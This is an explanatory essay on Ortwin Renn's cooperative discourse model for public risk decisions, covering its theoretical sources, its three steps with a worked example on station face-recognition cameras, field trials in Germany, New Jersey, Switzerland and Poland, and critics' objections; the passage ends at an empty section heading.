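# Ortwin Renn's cooperative discourse model and its use for decisions about AI risk

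## What problem was the model meant to solve, and where did it come from?

The cooperative discourse model is a procedure for public decisions about contested risks, such as where to put a waste facility or which energy policy a country should follow. It brings organised interests, technical experts and randomly selected citizens into one process and gives each group a separate job. *Public Participation in Decision Making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) states the conflict behind the model in its first sentence. People have a legitimate claim to a say in public decisions, but those decisions also need technical and economic knowledge that most people lack, and officials have to stay accountable for the result. Renn and his co-authors did not think an ideal solution existed, and they claimed only a "limited, but promising" future for their own procedure in the United States.

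Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist, directed the first national trial of the procedure from the Jülich Research Centre in the 1980s, led a second team at Clark University in Massachusetts, and then moved to Stuttgart. He led the team behind the 2005 risk framework of the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) and now works at the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Potsdam.

The procedure has three steps. First, stakeholder groups, which are organised groups that a decision affects or that believe it affects them, name the criteria they would use to judge the options. Next, experts estimate how each option performs on each criterion. Finally, panels of about 25 randomly selected citizens study the estimates for several days, weigh the criteria against one another and recommend a policy. The recommendation goes to the body with the legal power to decide, which can reject it.

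### Why the usual ways of deciding fell short

Renn and Thomas Webler, an American researcher on public participation who worked with him on most of the early papers, state the problem most fully in *Konfliktbewältigung durch Kooperation in der Umweltpolitik* ("resolving conflict through cooperation in environmental policy"), a German text revised from a lecture of June 1993. They wanted to know why disputes over incinerators, chemical plants and nuclear sites had become so bitter. In their account, the people near a plant carry most of the risk while the benefits go to distant consumers. Experts disagree in public, so an opponent can always cite one. Residents also often resent the way officials reached the decision more than they fear the plant. A better information campaign would address none of these causes, and Renn and Webler rejected the view that residents are ignorant or merely want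 the plant in someone else's town.

Renn and Webler then reviewed the existing ways of settling such disputes. Experts deciding alone may get the facts right, but they are no more entitled than other citizens to say which outcomes are preferable. Commonly, experts supply the facts and politicians choose, but this assumes that knowledge and interests can be cleanly separated, and it gives politicians no method for handling experts who disagree. Market prices deal poorly with harm to third parties and irreversible damage, and the state would have to set the price of clean air anyway. Closed-door bargaining between large associations looks like collusion to outsiders. Mediation includes local groups, but it still involves only organised parties, most of which have already committed to a position.

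Their own proposal had to meet two standards, *fairness* and *competence*, which run through all of Renn's later work on the subject. Fairness means that everyone whom a decision may affect has the same right to take part in making it. Competence depends on how far the procedure lets participants test one another's statements against the best available knowledge, by rules that all of them can follow. Renn and Webler judged the procedure because nobody can check, at the time of deciding, whether a decision's predicted consequences will come true.

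### Three kinds of knowledge

Renn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Stakeholder groups mainly hold knowledge that comes from social interests and advocacy, experts from technical expertise, and citizens from common sense and personal experience. Each group therefore has a different task in the model.

The division of tasks also follows from what each group does badly. Stakeholder groups are a good source of criteria because they have already spent time working out what is at stake. Many users of the same technique also let them score the options and weight the criteria, but Renn and colleagues did not, because they expected each group to choose scores and weights that supported the option it already favoured. Experts know most about consequences but should stay out of the trade-offs, which are political. Citizens will live with the results, and those selected at random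 answer to no voters or members, so they can change their minds without losing face.

Renn and Webler fault the experts-then-politicians model for treating facts and values as separable, yet their own procedure handles them in separate steps. Renn and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that their model is less rigid than it looks, since citizens may question both the stakeholders' criteria and the experts' estimates, and every group has some part in every step. This is a fair reply, but it depends on panels actually using their right to object.

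### Dienel, decision analysis and Habermas

The citizen panel is the oldest part of the model. Peter Dienel, a sociologist at the University of Wuppertal, devised it in the early 1970s under the name *Planungszelle*, or planning cell. He defined it as a group of randomly chosen citizens who are given paid leave from work for a limited time to work out solutions to a given, soluble planning problem, with the help of advisers on procedure. Dienel specified a soluble problem because he did not intend the cells as a forum for open-ended debate. Local governments in West Germany first used them for town planning. Cologne, for instance, asked panels to review plans for renewing a central district.

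Renn and Webler compare the citizens in Dienel's "planning cells" to lay judges because they hear witnesses, deliberate, and give written reasons for their conclusion. Renn and colleagues note that the comparison is limited, since a jury establishes what is true under legal rules, whereas a citizen panel chooses between preferences. Renn added two preparatory steps to Dienel's design, so that a panel starts from criteria that the contending groups have approved and estimates that experts have already debated.

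Those two steps come from decision analysis, a formal method for choosing between options. In its textbook form, a single decision maker lists objectives, estimates how well each option serves them, decides how much each objective matters, and combines the results. Renn and colleagues kept this sequence but assigned its parts to different people, because a public dispute involves many actors with different values. They also kept the assumption that people can decide what counts as a good outcome separately from judging which option delivers it.

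The third source is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communicative action distinguishes action that aims to change the world from speech that aims to convince other people. Anyone who makes a statement in such speech also makes a claim for it, which others may ask them to justify. Renn and Webler adopt four kinds of claim and attach a test to each.

| What the speaker claims | Example | How the others can test it |
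|---|---|---|
| The wording is intelligible | A definition or a translation | Are the terms clear and consistent? A definition can be useful or useless, but not true or false |
| A fact is true | "This filter will halve emissions" | The methods of the relevant science and peer review, or another test that the participants agree on |
| A feeling or promise is sincere | "I am simply afraid of it" | For promises, past conduct; for feelings, translation into a factual or normative statement |
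| A value or rule is right | A goal or an interest | Coherence, logical consistency, reciprocity, compatibility with the law |

The treatment of feelings is the most contestable part of the model. Renn and Webler want to leave room for emotion, since fear often points to a fact or a value that nobody has put into words. But they argue that raw fear allows only a yes or a no, and compromise needs positions in between. So they think a party should restate its fear as an argument, with a psychologist's help if it likes, and that only that party can say whether the restatement is accurate. They concede that some meaning is unavoidably lost.

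Renn and Webler disagreed with Habermas on three points. He held that the ordinary language people learn as they grow up equips them for such a discussion, but Renn and Webler doubted that this is enough for complex technical matters. They did not believe that people would give up tactical behaviour even under ideal conditions, and they doubted that everyday experience is enough to test every claim. They knew that Habermas was mainly describing an ideal way of arriving at shared norms, and that actual disputes about landfills were a secondary concern. Still, their three doubts explain much of the model's design. Because they did not think goodwill and ordinary language were enough, they designed a procedure that sends factual disputes to a workshop of experts and disputes about values to people without a fixed position.

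The name follows Habermas's terminology too. *Public Participation in Decision Making* refers only to a three-step model or procedure. In the lecture of the same year, Renn and Webler introduced the name "Kooperativer Diskurs" and first used it for an ideal form of discussion in which all parties have equal rights, agree beforehand on how they will decide, and open every statement to criticism. Later in the text, they presented the three steps as a practical way to approach that ideal. The English term appeared in 1995, when Webler, Kastenholz and Renn, in *Public Participation in Impact Assessment*, applied it to the siting of a waste facility in the Swiss canton of Aargau. Renn and Webler (1996) used the German name in the title of *Der kooperative Diskurs*, which describes the same three steps. But the usage never became strict. In 1997 Renn and other collaborators also used the name in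 connection with round tables of stakeholders, so a report that someone "used cooperative discourse" does not by itself show that randomly selected citizens took part.

### Fairness and competence as a yardstick

In late July 1992, before any of these papers appeared, twenty-two analysts and practitioners of public participation from the United States and Europe met for three days in Morschach, in the Swiss Alps. They discussed how environmental policy could both protect nature effectively and represent public values. The meeting led to a book, *Fairness and Competence in Citizen Participation*, edited by Renn, Webler and Wiedemann (1995). It covers eight forms of participation, including planning cells, citizens' juries, mediation and a Dutch national debate on energy, and follows the main chapter on each with a chapter of criticism. The criticism of planning cells focuses on "problems of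 legitimation". The book examines the final step of the three-step procedure, but not the three steps combined.

The standard for these comparisons comes from Webler (1995), *"Right" Discourse in Citizen Participation*. Webler begins with an evening meeting about a landfill, after which a state official declares the participation project a complete failure because nobody will now be able to site a landfill in that part of the state. The official's measure of success is whether the public agrees. The 1993 lecture uses fairness and competence instead, and a meeting that ends in a refusal could do well on both. Fairness depends on whether the people affected by the decision had an equal chance to take part, through elections, groups they had authorised or random selection, and whether any party enjoyed privileges in the discussion. Competence depends on whether participants could verify factual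 claims, heard every defensible view where the evidence was unsettled, and considered local experience alongside science.

### The American report of 1996

A committee of the US National Research Council addressed the same problem from the perspective of government agencies. Its 1996 report concerns "risk characterization", the account of a hazard that analysts prepare for decision-makers. In the opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the committee argues that such accounts should come out of an *analytic-deliberative process*. Analysis uses rigorous, replicable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation is discussion, reflection and persuasion, through which people raise issues, understand them better and reach decisions. It determines what the analysts should study, and their findings inform further deliberation.

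The committee gave the example of dioxin, whose health risks the US Environmental Protection Agency finished reassessing in 1994. The $6 million reassessment was meant to resolve a dispute about how much harm, particularly cancer, different levels of exposure cause. The committee doubted that even an agreed answer would have settled much. Someone deciding on a waste incinerator has to consider many other chemicals, and the neighbours may care more about whether it is fair to put another toxic site in a town that already has several. The committee gave three reasons for involving non-specialists such as these neighbours: government needs the consent of the governed, non-specialists know things that specialists miss, and participation may reduce conflict and build trust.

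The two groups had already been exchanging ideas. Renn and colleagues cite Paul Stern, later a co-editor of the American report, on their first page, and the National Academies list a chapter of the 1995 book in their references. In 1999 Renn used the committee's term in the title of a paper, "A Model for an Analytic-Deliberative Process in Risk Management", which presents cooperative discourse as a practical form of what the committee had recommended. The model mostly fits that recommendation, but the committee insists that analysis and citizen involvement are not separate steps to take in sequence, and Renn's model is a sequence. It can again be defended on the grounds that the model's groups overlap, since citizens can add criteria late in the process and experts appear before them as witnesses. However, the model has no regular way for a panel to send the experts back to work on a new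 question.

### The edition of 2025

*Fairness and Competence in Citizen Participation* (Renn, Webler and Schweizer, 2025) thoroughly revises the first book, thirty years later. An advocate and a critic again assess each of eight formats, but the list has changed: citizens' juries, decision theatres (computer-aided discussions of possible decisions), online deliberation, consensus conferences, deliberative polls, mediation, citizens' assemblies and multi-stakeholder platforms. Planning cells no longer have their own pair of chapters and appear in the theoretical part instead. The criteria have also expanded. Webler (2025), in *Legitimacy in Practice*, now sorts them by the legitimacy of a process's inputs, conduct and outcomes, so that they cover an agency's commitment to the process as well as the discussion itself.

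RIFS's *Methods for Fair Citizen Participation* (2026) summarises the editors' eight closing lessons. Some are unsurprising after three decades of practice: participation achieves nothing if the responsible body ignores the outcome, it should support elected government rather than replace it, good deliberation needs skilled moderators, and digital tools can shut people out. The editors also want diversity and equitable involvement as well as a representative sample. Two further lessons, which overlap a good deal, are that organisers should fit the format to the case and that complex problems often need several formats together. The last lesson favours Renn's model, which combined several formats from the start.

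The editors say that random selection makes participation fairer but can miss the most marginalised people, and they recommend focus groups or other formats aimed directly at them. *A Semi-Revisionist Perspective on Citizen Forums* (Bächtiger and Arnold, 2025) likewise finds that citizens' assemblies, juries and panels do not guarantee equal participation. The first step of the model's three-step procedure does little to prevent this, because it consults organised groups. Someone who belongs to no such group and does not answer the invitation to a panel has no part in choosing or weighing the criteria.

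## How do the three steps work?

Renn and colleagues set out the procedure in 1993 in enough detail for another team to repeat it. To see how the procedure uses numbers, suppose a transport authority must choose among three options for face recognition cameras in its railway stations: a ban, use under a judge's warrant to look for a named person, and general use, in which the cameras check every passer-by against a police list.

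A research team organises the process. It drafts the joint list of criteria, the summary of expert estimates and the citizens' report, and asks the contributors to each document to approve it.

### Step 1: criteria from stakeholder groups

The team interviews several representatives of each stakeholder group about what they would consider when judging the options. Analysts arrange the answers in a *value tree*, a hierarchy that runs from general values at the top to measurable criteria at the bottom. In the station example, a civil liberties group might put privacy at the top, freedom from being tracked below it, and the number of travellers whose faces the system stores at the bottom. Each group corrects its tree until it is satisfied. To reach measurable criteria, a group has to say what would count as more or less of what it values. Renn and colleagues expected this to expose inconsistencies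 and hidden agendas.

The analysts then merge the separate trees into one and ask every group to approve the result. No group would approve it if that meant agreeing that all its opponents' concerns matter, so each group may give zero weight to any criterion it considers irrelevant. A rail operator, for example, can give zero weight to freedom from being tracked and still approve the tree, while the criterion remains in it for the other groups. In *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives*, Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt (1987) built a joint tree from interviews with nine organisations as different as the Catholic Church, the trade union federation and the national industry association.

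Stakeholders assign no weights except zero, because Renn and colleagues expected them to choose any others tactically. For example, a police union that wants cameras everywhere could put nearly all the weight on security and get the result it already favored. Groups can also choose criteria tactically. A concern listed under five headings may collect more total weight than if it were listed once, so the analysts who merge the trees have to watch for this.

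The stakeholder groups stay involved after this step. They can tell the experts which effects they expect from an option, and they can make the case to the citizens for the option they prefer.

### Step 2: estimates from experts

The research team, or an outside group, next turns each criterion into an indicator, which is a rule for measuring it. The stakeholder groups check the indicators before anyone applies them. A group that has accepted a way of measuring privacy will find it harder to reject a result it dislikes. The team also assembles the options at this stage, preferably once the criteria exist.

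Experts then rate every option on every indicator in a *Group Delphi*, a workshop of one or two days. It adapts the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND used for forecasts. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes the ordinary Delphi. Participants answer a questionnaire individually, the organisers send back an anonymous summary, usually a statistical one, and everyone answers again. The group's final opinion is a statistical score. Opinions usually converge over the rounds, and anonymity makes it easy for participants to change their minds. But they never meet, so they cannot question one another about their reasons.

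The Group Delphi gives up anonymity so that experts can defend their ratings in front of each other. After an opening session, the organisers divide the experts at random into groups of three or four. Each group fills in the questionnaire together and tries to agree, although members may record a minority vote. The organisers then compare the groups' ratings with the median, and the groups furthest from it must explain their ratings to everyone. The further a group is from the median, the more time it gets. The organisers then reshuffle the groups, hand out the same questionnaire and repeat the cycle until the answers stop changing or everyone has run out of arguments. Finally, all the participants receive the results for comment.

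In the station example, four groups rate the security benefit of use under warrant at 3, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10. The median is 6, so the group that gave the 3 must defend its rating. Perhaps it argues that the police seldom have a usable photograph of the person they want. If the other groups had overlooked this, their ratings should fall in the next round. If they have a good answer, the low rating should rise. If neither side persuades the other, the organisers report both ratings with the reasons for each.

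The reshuffling works best when the number of experts is a perfect square. With sixteen people in four groups, every new group can include one member of each old one, so each new group has someone who heard each old group's reasoning firsthand. Renn, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Delphi on economic perspectives on climate policy measures*, recommend nine, sixteen or twenty-five participants for this reason. They invited sixteen to an online workshop run from Berlin in May 2024, but cancellations left twelve.

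Choosing the experts took a lot of work. The team began with nearly a hundred names and set a minimum publication record, either an h-index of 15 (at least 15 papers that other researchers have each cited at least 15 times) or ten peer-reviewed papers in five years. It then balanced the list by discipline, gender and school of economic thought. Two of the final twelve trusted markets almost entirely, and two wanted to abandon an economy driven by growth. The organisers wanted to include every position that economists seriously defend, regardless of which view had a majority.

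Discussion narrowed some of the disagreements among the experts. In the first round, they proposed subsidies for switching from fossil-fuel heating that ranged from nothing to half of the investment. By the second round, most had settled on 10 to 20 per cent, partly because they thought generous subsidies would push up prices.

This step produces a *performance profile* for each option, which records the range of defensible ratings on each indicator, how the experts divide, and why some of them disagree with the rest. In Berlin, the organisers turned the ratings into posters for a forum of 63 citizens, with bigger circles where more experts agreed. Thirty-four of the citizens later rated how well the workshop had prepared them, and about three-fifths of those chose one of the top two marks out of five. That is mildly encouraging, but nearly half of the forum did not answer. The researchers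 had also chosen the policy measures themselves, partly from newspaper articles, so the workshop did not test whether experts can work from a stakeholder value tree.

Renn and colleagues count the loss of anonymity as a shortcoming, but think that meeting face to face makes it much easier to tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. Renn, Webler and Johnson (1991), in *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, add that the workshop gives only a "snapshot" of what the experts thought on the day. A junior researcher may also hesitate to contradict a famous professor in a group of four. The minority vote helps a little, but the professor can see who casts it.

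### Step 3: evaluation by citizens

The *citizen panel* meets for three to five days. In Germany, the organisers paid members a fee or arranged leave from work, gave them a contract and called them "value consultants" to show that the sponsor took their work seriously. Stakeholders and officials may appear as witnesses but cannot be members. Renn and colleagues preferred a random draw to a sample chosen to represent social groups, partly because randomly drawn people do not depend on one another outside the panel and so have little to lose by speaking up.

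The panel begins with lectures, reading and often a field trip, and then hears conflicting interpretations of the evidence. Renn and his co-authors distinguish three levels of dispute, each of which needs different information:

- For disputes about facts, the panel receives the results of the Group Delphi and can question experts from opposing camps.
- For disputes about whether an institution can be trusted to manage the risk, its representatives and its critics both present their case.
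- For disputes about values and ways of life, the panellists talk in small groups, with the stakeholders' value trees in front of them.

They warn that agencies tend to recast disputes about trust or values as disputes about facts, which officials are most comfortable handling. Citizens then have to present their values as factual claims, and officials conclude that the public is irrational. For example, a police spokesman treats a question of trust as a question of fact when he answers "Why should we trust you with these cameras?" by quoting an error rate.

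When opposing camps cannot hold a useful debate in person, the organisers let each side record a video statement and redo it as often as it likes. Experts with different views also review the teaching material. Even so, Renn and colleagues concede that the information is never complete or unbiased.

The panel now receives the joint value tree. Panellists may add criteria and options, but they may not delete a criterion that came from a stakeholder group. Working alone and in small groups, they turn the experts' estimates into *utilities*, numbers that express how good they find each result. Two people can accept the same estimate of a camera system's cost and still give it different utilities. They also weigh the criteria against one another. The research team then calculates a score for each option:

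score = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the option's utility on the first criterion, *w*₁ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. The sum makes sense only if the criteria do not overlap, because overlapping criteria count the same benefit twice.

One panellist in the station example cares most about privacy. Her numbers, on a scale from 0 to 10, look like this:

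| Criterion | Weight | Ban | Use under warrant | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Security | 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **7.4** | **6.3** | **3.5** |

The ban gets the highest score, 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4. In the sequence that Renn and colleagues laid out in 1991, panellists give their overall judgement before they see their scores, and this panellist has said that she prefers the warrant rule. Under textbook decision analysis, she ought to choose the ban. Here, the team tells her about the mismatch and asks what might explain it.

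She has been thinking about lost children and confused elderly people, and no criterion on the tree covers finding them. She adds one with a weight of 0.2, and the other weights fall by a fifth, to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. On the new criterion she gives the ban 0 and the other two options 9 each. The total scores become 5.92 for the ban, 6.84 for use under warrant and 4.6 for general use, which now agrees with her judgement. Any weight above about 0.11 for the new criterion would have put use under warrant ahead.

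She could also have decided that the ban was right after all. The score is there to make her think, and the recommendation always rests on her overall judgement. This protects the panel from a formula that leaves something out, but someone who reads the weights and utilities afterwards cannot work out from them what the panel recommended. Nor can they tell from the arithmetic whether a panellist discovered a neglected value or invented a criterion to rescue her first choice, as Renn and colleagues feared stakeholders would. A panellist has less reason than a stakeholder to do this, and she has to explain the new criterion to the others.

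The panellists then make their final individual decisions, vote on each option in the full session and write down their reasons. Working groups draft the recommendations, and the facilitator writes them up as a citizens' report. About two months later, the panel usually meets again for an evening to check the report before it goes to the sponsor, the press and the interested groups.

### Can facts and values be kept apart?

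Renn and colleagues acknowledge that value trees depend on an assumption they kept from decision analysis, that people can choose criteria separately from assessing options. Many sociologists of science think this separation is impossible in any serious controversy.

Pellizzoni (2010), in *Environmental Knowledge and Deliberative Democracy*, criticises citizens' juries, deliberative polls and most similar forums for dividing people into those with knowledge and those with only interests and values, so that experts set the frame within which everyone else talks. He draws on Alan Irwin and Brian Wynne, who hold that in public disputes scientific knowledge "embodies implicit models or assumptions about the social world". For instance, an expert who rates the accuracy of face recognition has to decide how bad it is to stop an innocent traveller compared with missing a suspect. Pellizzoni also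 argues that a balanced set of experts can make this problem worse, because their differences seem to cancel out and the factual frame looks more solid than it is. Stirling, in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, similarly complains that public participation is often tacked on to the "real" business of expert assessment.

Evidence from Renn's own collaborators supports the critics. In *A novel approach to reducing uncertainty*, Webler, Levine and colleagues (1991) ran a Group Delphi on the risks of spreading sewage sludge on farmland. The experts' numerical ratings differed radically between a hypothetical academic context and a public one, which suggests that the ratings reflected the audience as well as the hazard. A related problem arose at the Berlin workshop, where Renn and colleagues asked their economists about meat-free days in public canteens. The two strongest believers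 in markets demanded free choice for consumers, while others defended vegetarian-only canteens as serving the public good. The three-step procedure is supposed to leave such political arguments to the citizens.

In *Discriminating Citizens*, Evans and Plows accept that all expertise carries values but still defend separate expert and citizen phases, and they name cooperative discourse as a way to organise them. In their view, the expert phase addresses what the world is like, and the citizen phase addresses what society should do, including whether the experts were studying the right thing. They would admit people to the expert phase for their experience, with or without a degree, as when AIDS activists learned enough to challenge medical researchers. They would reserve the citizen phase for people with no prior involvement, whose detachment they regard as a virtue. This seems the best defence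 of Renn's division of labour, but it requires a broader expert workshop than the one in Berlin, where the publication threshold would have excluded most such activists.

Renn replies that each group may question the others' work. This partly answers the objection, because a panel can reject a frame that it notices. It helps less when a panel wants to replace the frame. The woman who added "missing people" to her list of criteria had no performance profile for that criterion, because the experts had finished their workshop before anyone thought of it. She could ask a witness, but the scores of 0, 9 and 9 that changed her result were largely her own guesses.

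## What happened when it was tried?

The procedure's first national trial was also its most ambitious. In August 1982 the West German Ministry of Research and Technology commissioned a study of which of four energy policy scenarios the public preferred and why. A parliamentary commission had drawn up the scenarios in 1979. Renn's team at Jülich worked on the study for three years.

### The West German energy study

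Renn and colleagues report that the team interviewed 13 stakeholder groups and collected 141 criteria, though the 1987 paper on the joint value tree gives the number of groups as nine. About 30 experts then estimated how each scenario would perform. The Group Delphi covered only the social, political and psychological effects. The team hired outside institutes, such as Prognos in Basel, for the technical, economic, environmental and international effects. The panels' figures on cost and pollution therefore did not come from the face-to-face argument that the model prescribes.

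Roughly 600 people in seven communities took part in citizen panels. Each of the 24 panels had about 25 members and met for four consecutive days. Only 20 per cent of the people invited took part. The participants resembled the country well in age, gender and education, but less well in occupation. Hardly any self-employed people could give up four days, while housewives, pensioners and public servants were slightly overrepresented. Renn and colleagues point out that this tilts the panels towards people on low incomes, unlike most forms of participation. They compared only demographics, which doesn't show whether the people who accepted already cared more about energy than those who did not.

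The panels unanimously rejected the scenario with a high energy supply and asked for a policy built on conservation and efficiency. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for a transitional period. They also wanted stricter environmental rules for fossil fuels, even if this made energy more expensive. Renn and colleagues recount that Swedish voters had chosen much the same compromise on nuclear power in a referendum.

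The government's response to the advice is unclear, and Renn and his co-authors don't mention one. They write that West German authorities often adopted what panels recommended. But the two cases they describe were local, one in Cologne and the other in a relocated community that let panels plan its energy supply, and neither involved a serious conflict. The ministry had commissioned the energy study to measure informed opinion, so it had committed itself to very little.

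### Two disputes over waste

In July 1988 the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection asked Renn's team at Clark University to try the procedure on sewage sludge. Rutgers University wanted to spread sludge on a research farm in Hunterdon County and needed a state permit. Sludge is a useful fertiliser but can carry heavy metals and other contaminants into soil, crops and water. Although New Jersey's rules were among the strictest in the country, residents elsewhere in the state had fought such permits fiercely. The department hoped that county residents would draft conditions under which they could accept the experiment.

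Renn and colleagues adapted the German model to what they took to be American expectations. They let organised stakeholders take part, invited everyone whose land bordered the farm, paid nobody and spread the meetings over two weekends. Local groups showed little interest at first, so the team used transcripts of earlier hearings and interviews with local people instead of stakeholder value trees. In October, nine experts held a Group Delphi and agreed that the state's rules were more than adequate for every contaminant except lead.

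Two panels met in mid-November. One consisted of randomly selected residents and the farm's neighbours, the other of local and regional stakeholders. The organisers planned to merge them on the second weekend, but the neighbours made it clear that they rejected the experiment altogether, so the panels merged at once and spent the first weekend discussing the experiment's risks. Many more people came to the second weekend. In the opening session they decided to continue without the organisers, and they later held several meetings of their own. They advised the department to reject the proposal, and Rutgers withdrew it.

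The experts had expected residents to worry about odour, traffic and groundwater. According to Renn and colleagues, residents were more concerned that people would see their farming community as a "waste dump" and that pollutants would damage the farmland in the long run. They also feared that a small experiment would grow into a large programme, although neither Rutgers nor the county planned this.

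The contrast is less sharp in the panellists' own list of 25 concerns. The top three were monitoring after the spreading had stopped, property values, and a time limit on the spreading. Groundwater and transport ranked lower, and odour was not ranked. So the experts were partly right about what bothered people, but they missed two questions that people could not answer from a table of heavy metals: who would still be checking the soil in ten years, and what the farm would be used for next.

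Renn and his co-authors blame the revolt mainly on political culture. They say German participants were almost grateful that someone had planned a procedure for them, whereas Americans suspected a hidden agenda. Culture may be part of the explanation, but the team had changed too many things at once to tell from this comparison. The German panels consisted of randomly selected people with no special stake, while the New Jersey organisers had invited the landowners who stood to lose most. A few weeks earlier, county officials had also chosen a site near the farm for a landfill. Renn and his colleagues acknowledge that a local coordinator could have warned them about the landfill, and they recommend a meeting two weeks beforehand at which participants can change the agenda.

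The New Jersey panels also had only one proposal to accept or refuse. In the Swiss canton of Aargau, citizens had to choose among possible sites for a landfill, and the result was quite different. Renn, Webler and Kastenholz (1996), in *Procedural and Substantive Fairness in Landfill Siting*, present the case as an application of discourse ethics with added checks on competence and the fairness of the outcome. Two Zurich ethicists, Rippe and Schaber (1999), give an outside account in *Democracy and Environmental Decision-Making*.

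Twelve communities had potentially suitable sites, and one refused to take part. Citizens of the others met regularly for six months in four committees. At first they suspected that the process was a psychological trick to calm the population, and 80 per cent thought their own community was the wrong place. By the end most had changed their minds, and all four committees ranked the small township of Schinznach first. The committees disagreed about second place, which makes it less likely that the organisers had steered them to a complete ranking.

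Delegates from the four committees then met to produce a joint recommendation, and the agreement broke down. Delegates from the communities at the top of the lists began to defend their home towns against the result they had earlier supported. The joint committee eventually chose Schinznach because the four lists left it few other options.

This makes Rippe and Schaber optimistic about what panels can achieve, but with reservations. Thirty per cent of the participants regarded the exercise as a game because the panels could only advise. Some of the people from Schinznach had agreed that the landfill belonged there, and Rippe and Schaber doubt that they would have done so if their vote had been binding. The joint committee's wavering suggests that they are right. They think giving panels the power to decide would not help, because organised interests would then try to capture them.

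### Data networks and food policy

The nearest precedent for decisions about AI is a set of German panels on data networks, which began in the 1980s. The federal research ministry paid for the first of them, and the German Post Corporation continued the work. The panels had to recommend rules on citizens' access to data banks, the protection of privacy, prices, and the services that would make data networks attractive to private customers. Renn and colleagues describe these questions but not the panels' answers, and do not say whether value trees or a Group Delphi preceded the panels. The case shows that German institutions were willing to put questions about privacy and data to randomly selected citizens, but it is poor evidence about the three steps used together.

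The sponsor, the Post Corporation, had the exclusive right to run the cable networks and also regulated the telephone system, so it was paying for advice on how to regulate its own business. A panel can still give honest advice in that situation, but the sponsor decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

More recent trials have mostly kept the experts and the citizens but left out the stakeholders' value tree. The partners in REAL DEAL, a European Union project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tested combinations of participation formats in 13 countries. Several of these trials used a Group Delphi to prepare for a citizens' forum, as in the Berlin workshop on climate policy.

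*RIFS's Poland Citizens' Assembly on Food Policy* describes another trial. Sixteen experts met online in early May 2024, and an assembly in Warsaw then spent two weekends discussing how to make food in Poland high-quality and environmentally friendly by 2030. The organisers found most participants by dialling random telephone numbers, and from those willing they chose a group of 65 that matched the population in age, gender, education and place of residence. They paid participants by the hour and let them bring their families. Even so, 58 of the 65 came to the first weekend and 52 to the second.

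Talks by experts took up most of the first weekend, and the organisers chose two speakers with different or opposing views for each topic. The results of the Group Delphi came only at the start of the second weekend, in a short presentation. Some participants were surprised that the experts did not agree. The moderators told them that questions on which experts differ are the ones best suited to citizens. This may not always hold, because experts can also disagree about a fact that nobody in the room can settle.

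Thirty-two recommendations reached the required 80 per cent support. The two most popular, each with 96 per cent, were for more education about food and for tighter standards on pesticide residues and other harmful substances. Many of the others were for subsidies, inspections or information campaigns, and none included spending cuts or taxes to fund them. The participants voted on each proposal separately, so they never had to trade one against another, as the model's weighting of criteria would have required. The West German panels had at least accepted higher energy prices in return for cleaner air.

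The national government had not commissioned the assembly. A deputy director from the agriculture ministry attended the last day and commented on the recommendations. The ministry indicated that it would support a follow-up meeting.

### The reviewers' objections

A board of scientists, administrators and stakeholder representatives reviewed the energy study. They thought well of the value trees and the Group Delphi, and directed nearly all their criticism at the citizen panels. Some reviewers still found the panels useful. Jungermann saw them as a way to detect conflicts early, and Schäfer compared them to policy consultants, who advise politicians without replacing them. But several reviewers refused to grant the citizens' recommendations any legitimacy. This summary of the criticisms comes from Renn and his colleagues, and the critics may have put them more forcefully.

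The most basic criticism was that untrained people cannot understand complex scientific data or turn it into sensible advice. Renn and his co-authors answer that juries face the same accusation, that American public life relies on lay committees, and that West German authorities often accepted what panels proposed. The last point shows that officials found the recommendations acceptable, but not that panellists had understood the evidence. The trials offer better support. The energy panels reached a position that involved real costs, and the New Jersey residents raised long-term problems that nine specialists had not expected them to raise. But the organisers do not report testing what participants had understood in any of these cases. Even the Berlin survey by Renn and colleagues measured only how well informed people felt.

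Other reviewers feared manipulation, since the people who run a panel also choose what it reads. Renn and colleagues reply that experts review the material, and that the organisers separate facts on which all experts agree from interpretations and from personal opinions. They also say that no way of making decisions is free of bias. In New Jersey, participants dismissed their organisers after one weekend, which suggests they were not easy to manipulate, though a panel of strangers with no land at stake might be less alert.

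A more likely source of bias is the choice of options and witnesses, which balanced reading material cannot correct. A parliamentary commission wrote the energy scenarios, and the researchers in Berlin picked the climate measures. In Warsaw the organisers made an open call for statements from interested groups. Farmers had been protesting against the European Green Deal in the months before, but the four organisations that sent videos were a bird protection society, a food cooperative, an animal welfare group and an institute called Green REV. Any farmers' union could have replied, but the assembly heard organised interests mainly from one side of the dispute. Rippe and Schaber similarly argue that in Danish consensus conferences, where lay volunteers question experts, whoever chooses the experts settles part of the result in advance. They would like the citizens to be selected at random,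 but this would not change how the experts are chosen.

The reviewers also said that the panels neglect organised interest groups, and those groups tend to agree. Renn and colleagues report that most opposition to the model comes from stakeholders, who are reluctant to hand influence to randomly chosen citizens. They reply that stakeholders have their own part in the procedure, and that the panels supplement existing ways of deciding. They expect stakeholders to consent in four situations:

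- a deadlock is hurting all of them;
- they believe that their arguments will win the panel over;
- the agency is strong enough to impose the procedure;
- public opinion demands it, and refusing would cost them support.

In two of the four cases on this list, the groups give in to pressure. In another they expect to win, which Renn and colleagues admit will cause trouble if the panel decides against them. The reply that stakeholders have a proper role holds for the energy study, where they shaped the criteria, but it is much weaker for New Jersey and Warsaw, where they had no joint value tree to approve.

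The political scientist Ulrich von Alemann argued that community dynamics and tactical behaviour could disrupt a panel. Renn and colleagues answered that the format is flexible enough to adapt. The evidence favours von Alemann, since neighbours took over the process in New Jersey and local loyalties nearly undid the agreement in Aargau. The national energy panels ran smoothly, and the trouble came where people were deciding about land near their own homes. This also fits poorly with the views of the reviewers, who all thought the panels competent on local matters and disagreed only about regional and national ones.

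### Fairness and competence in practice

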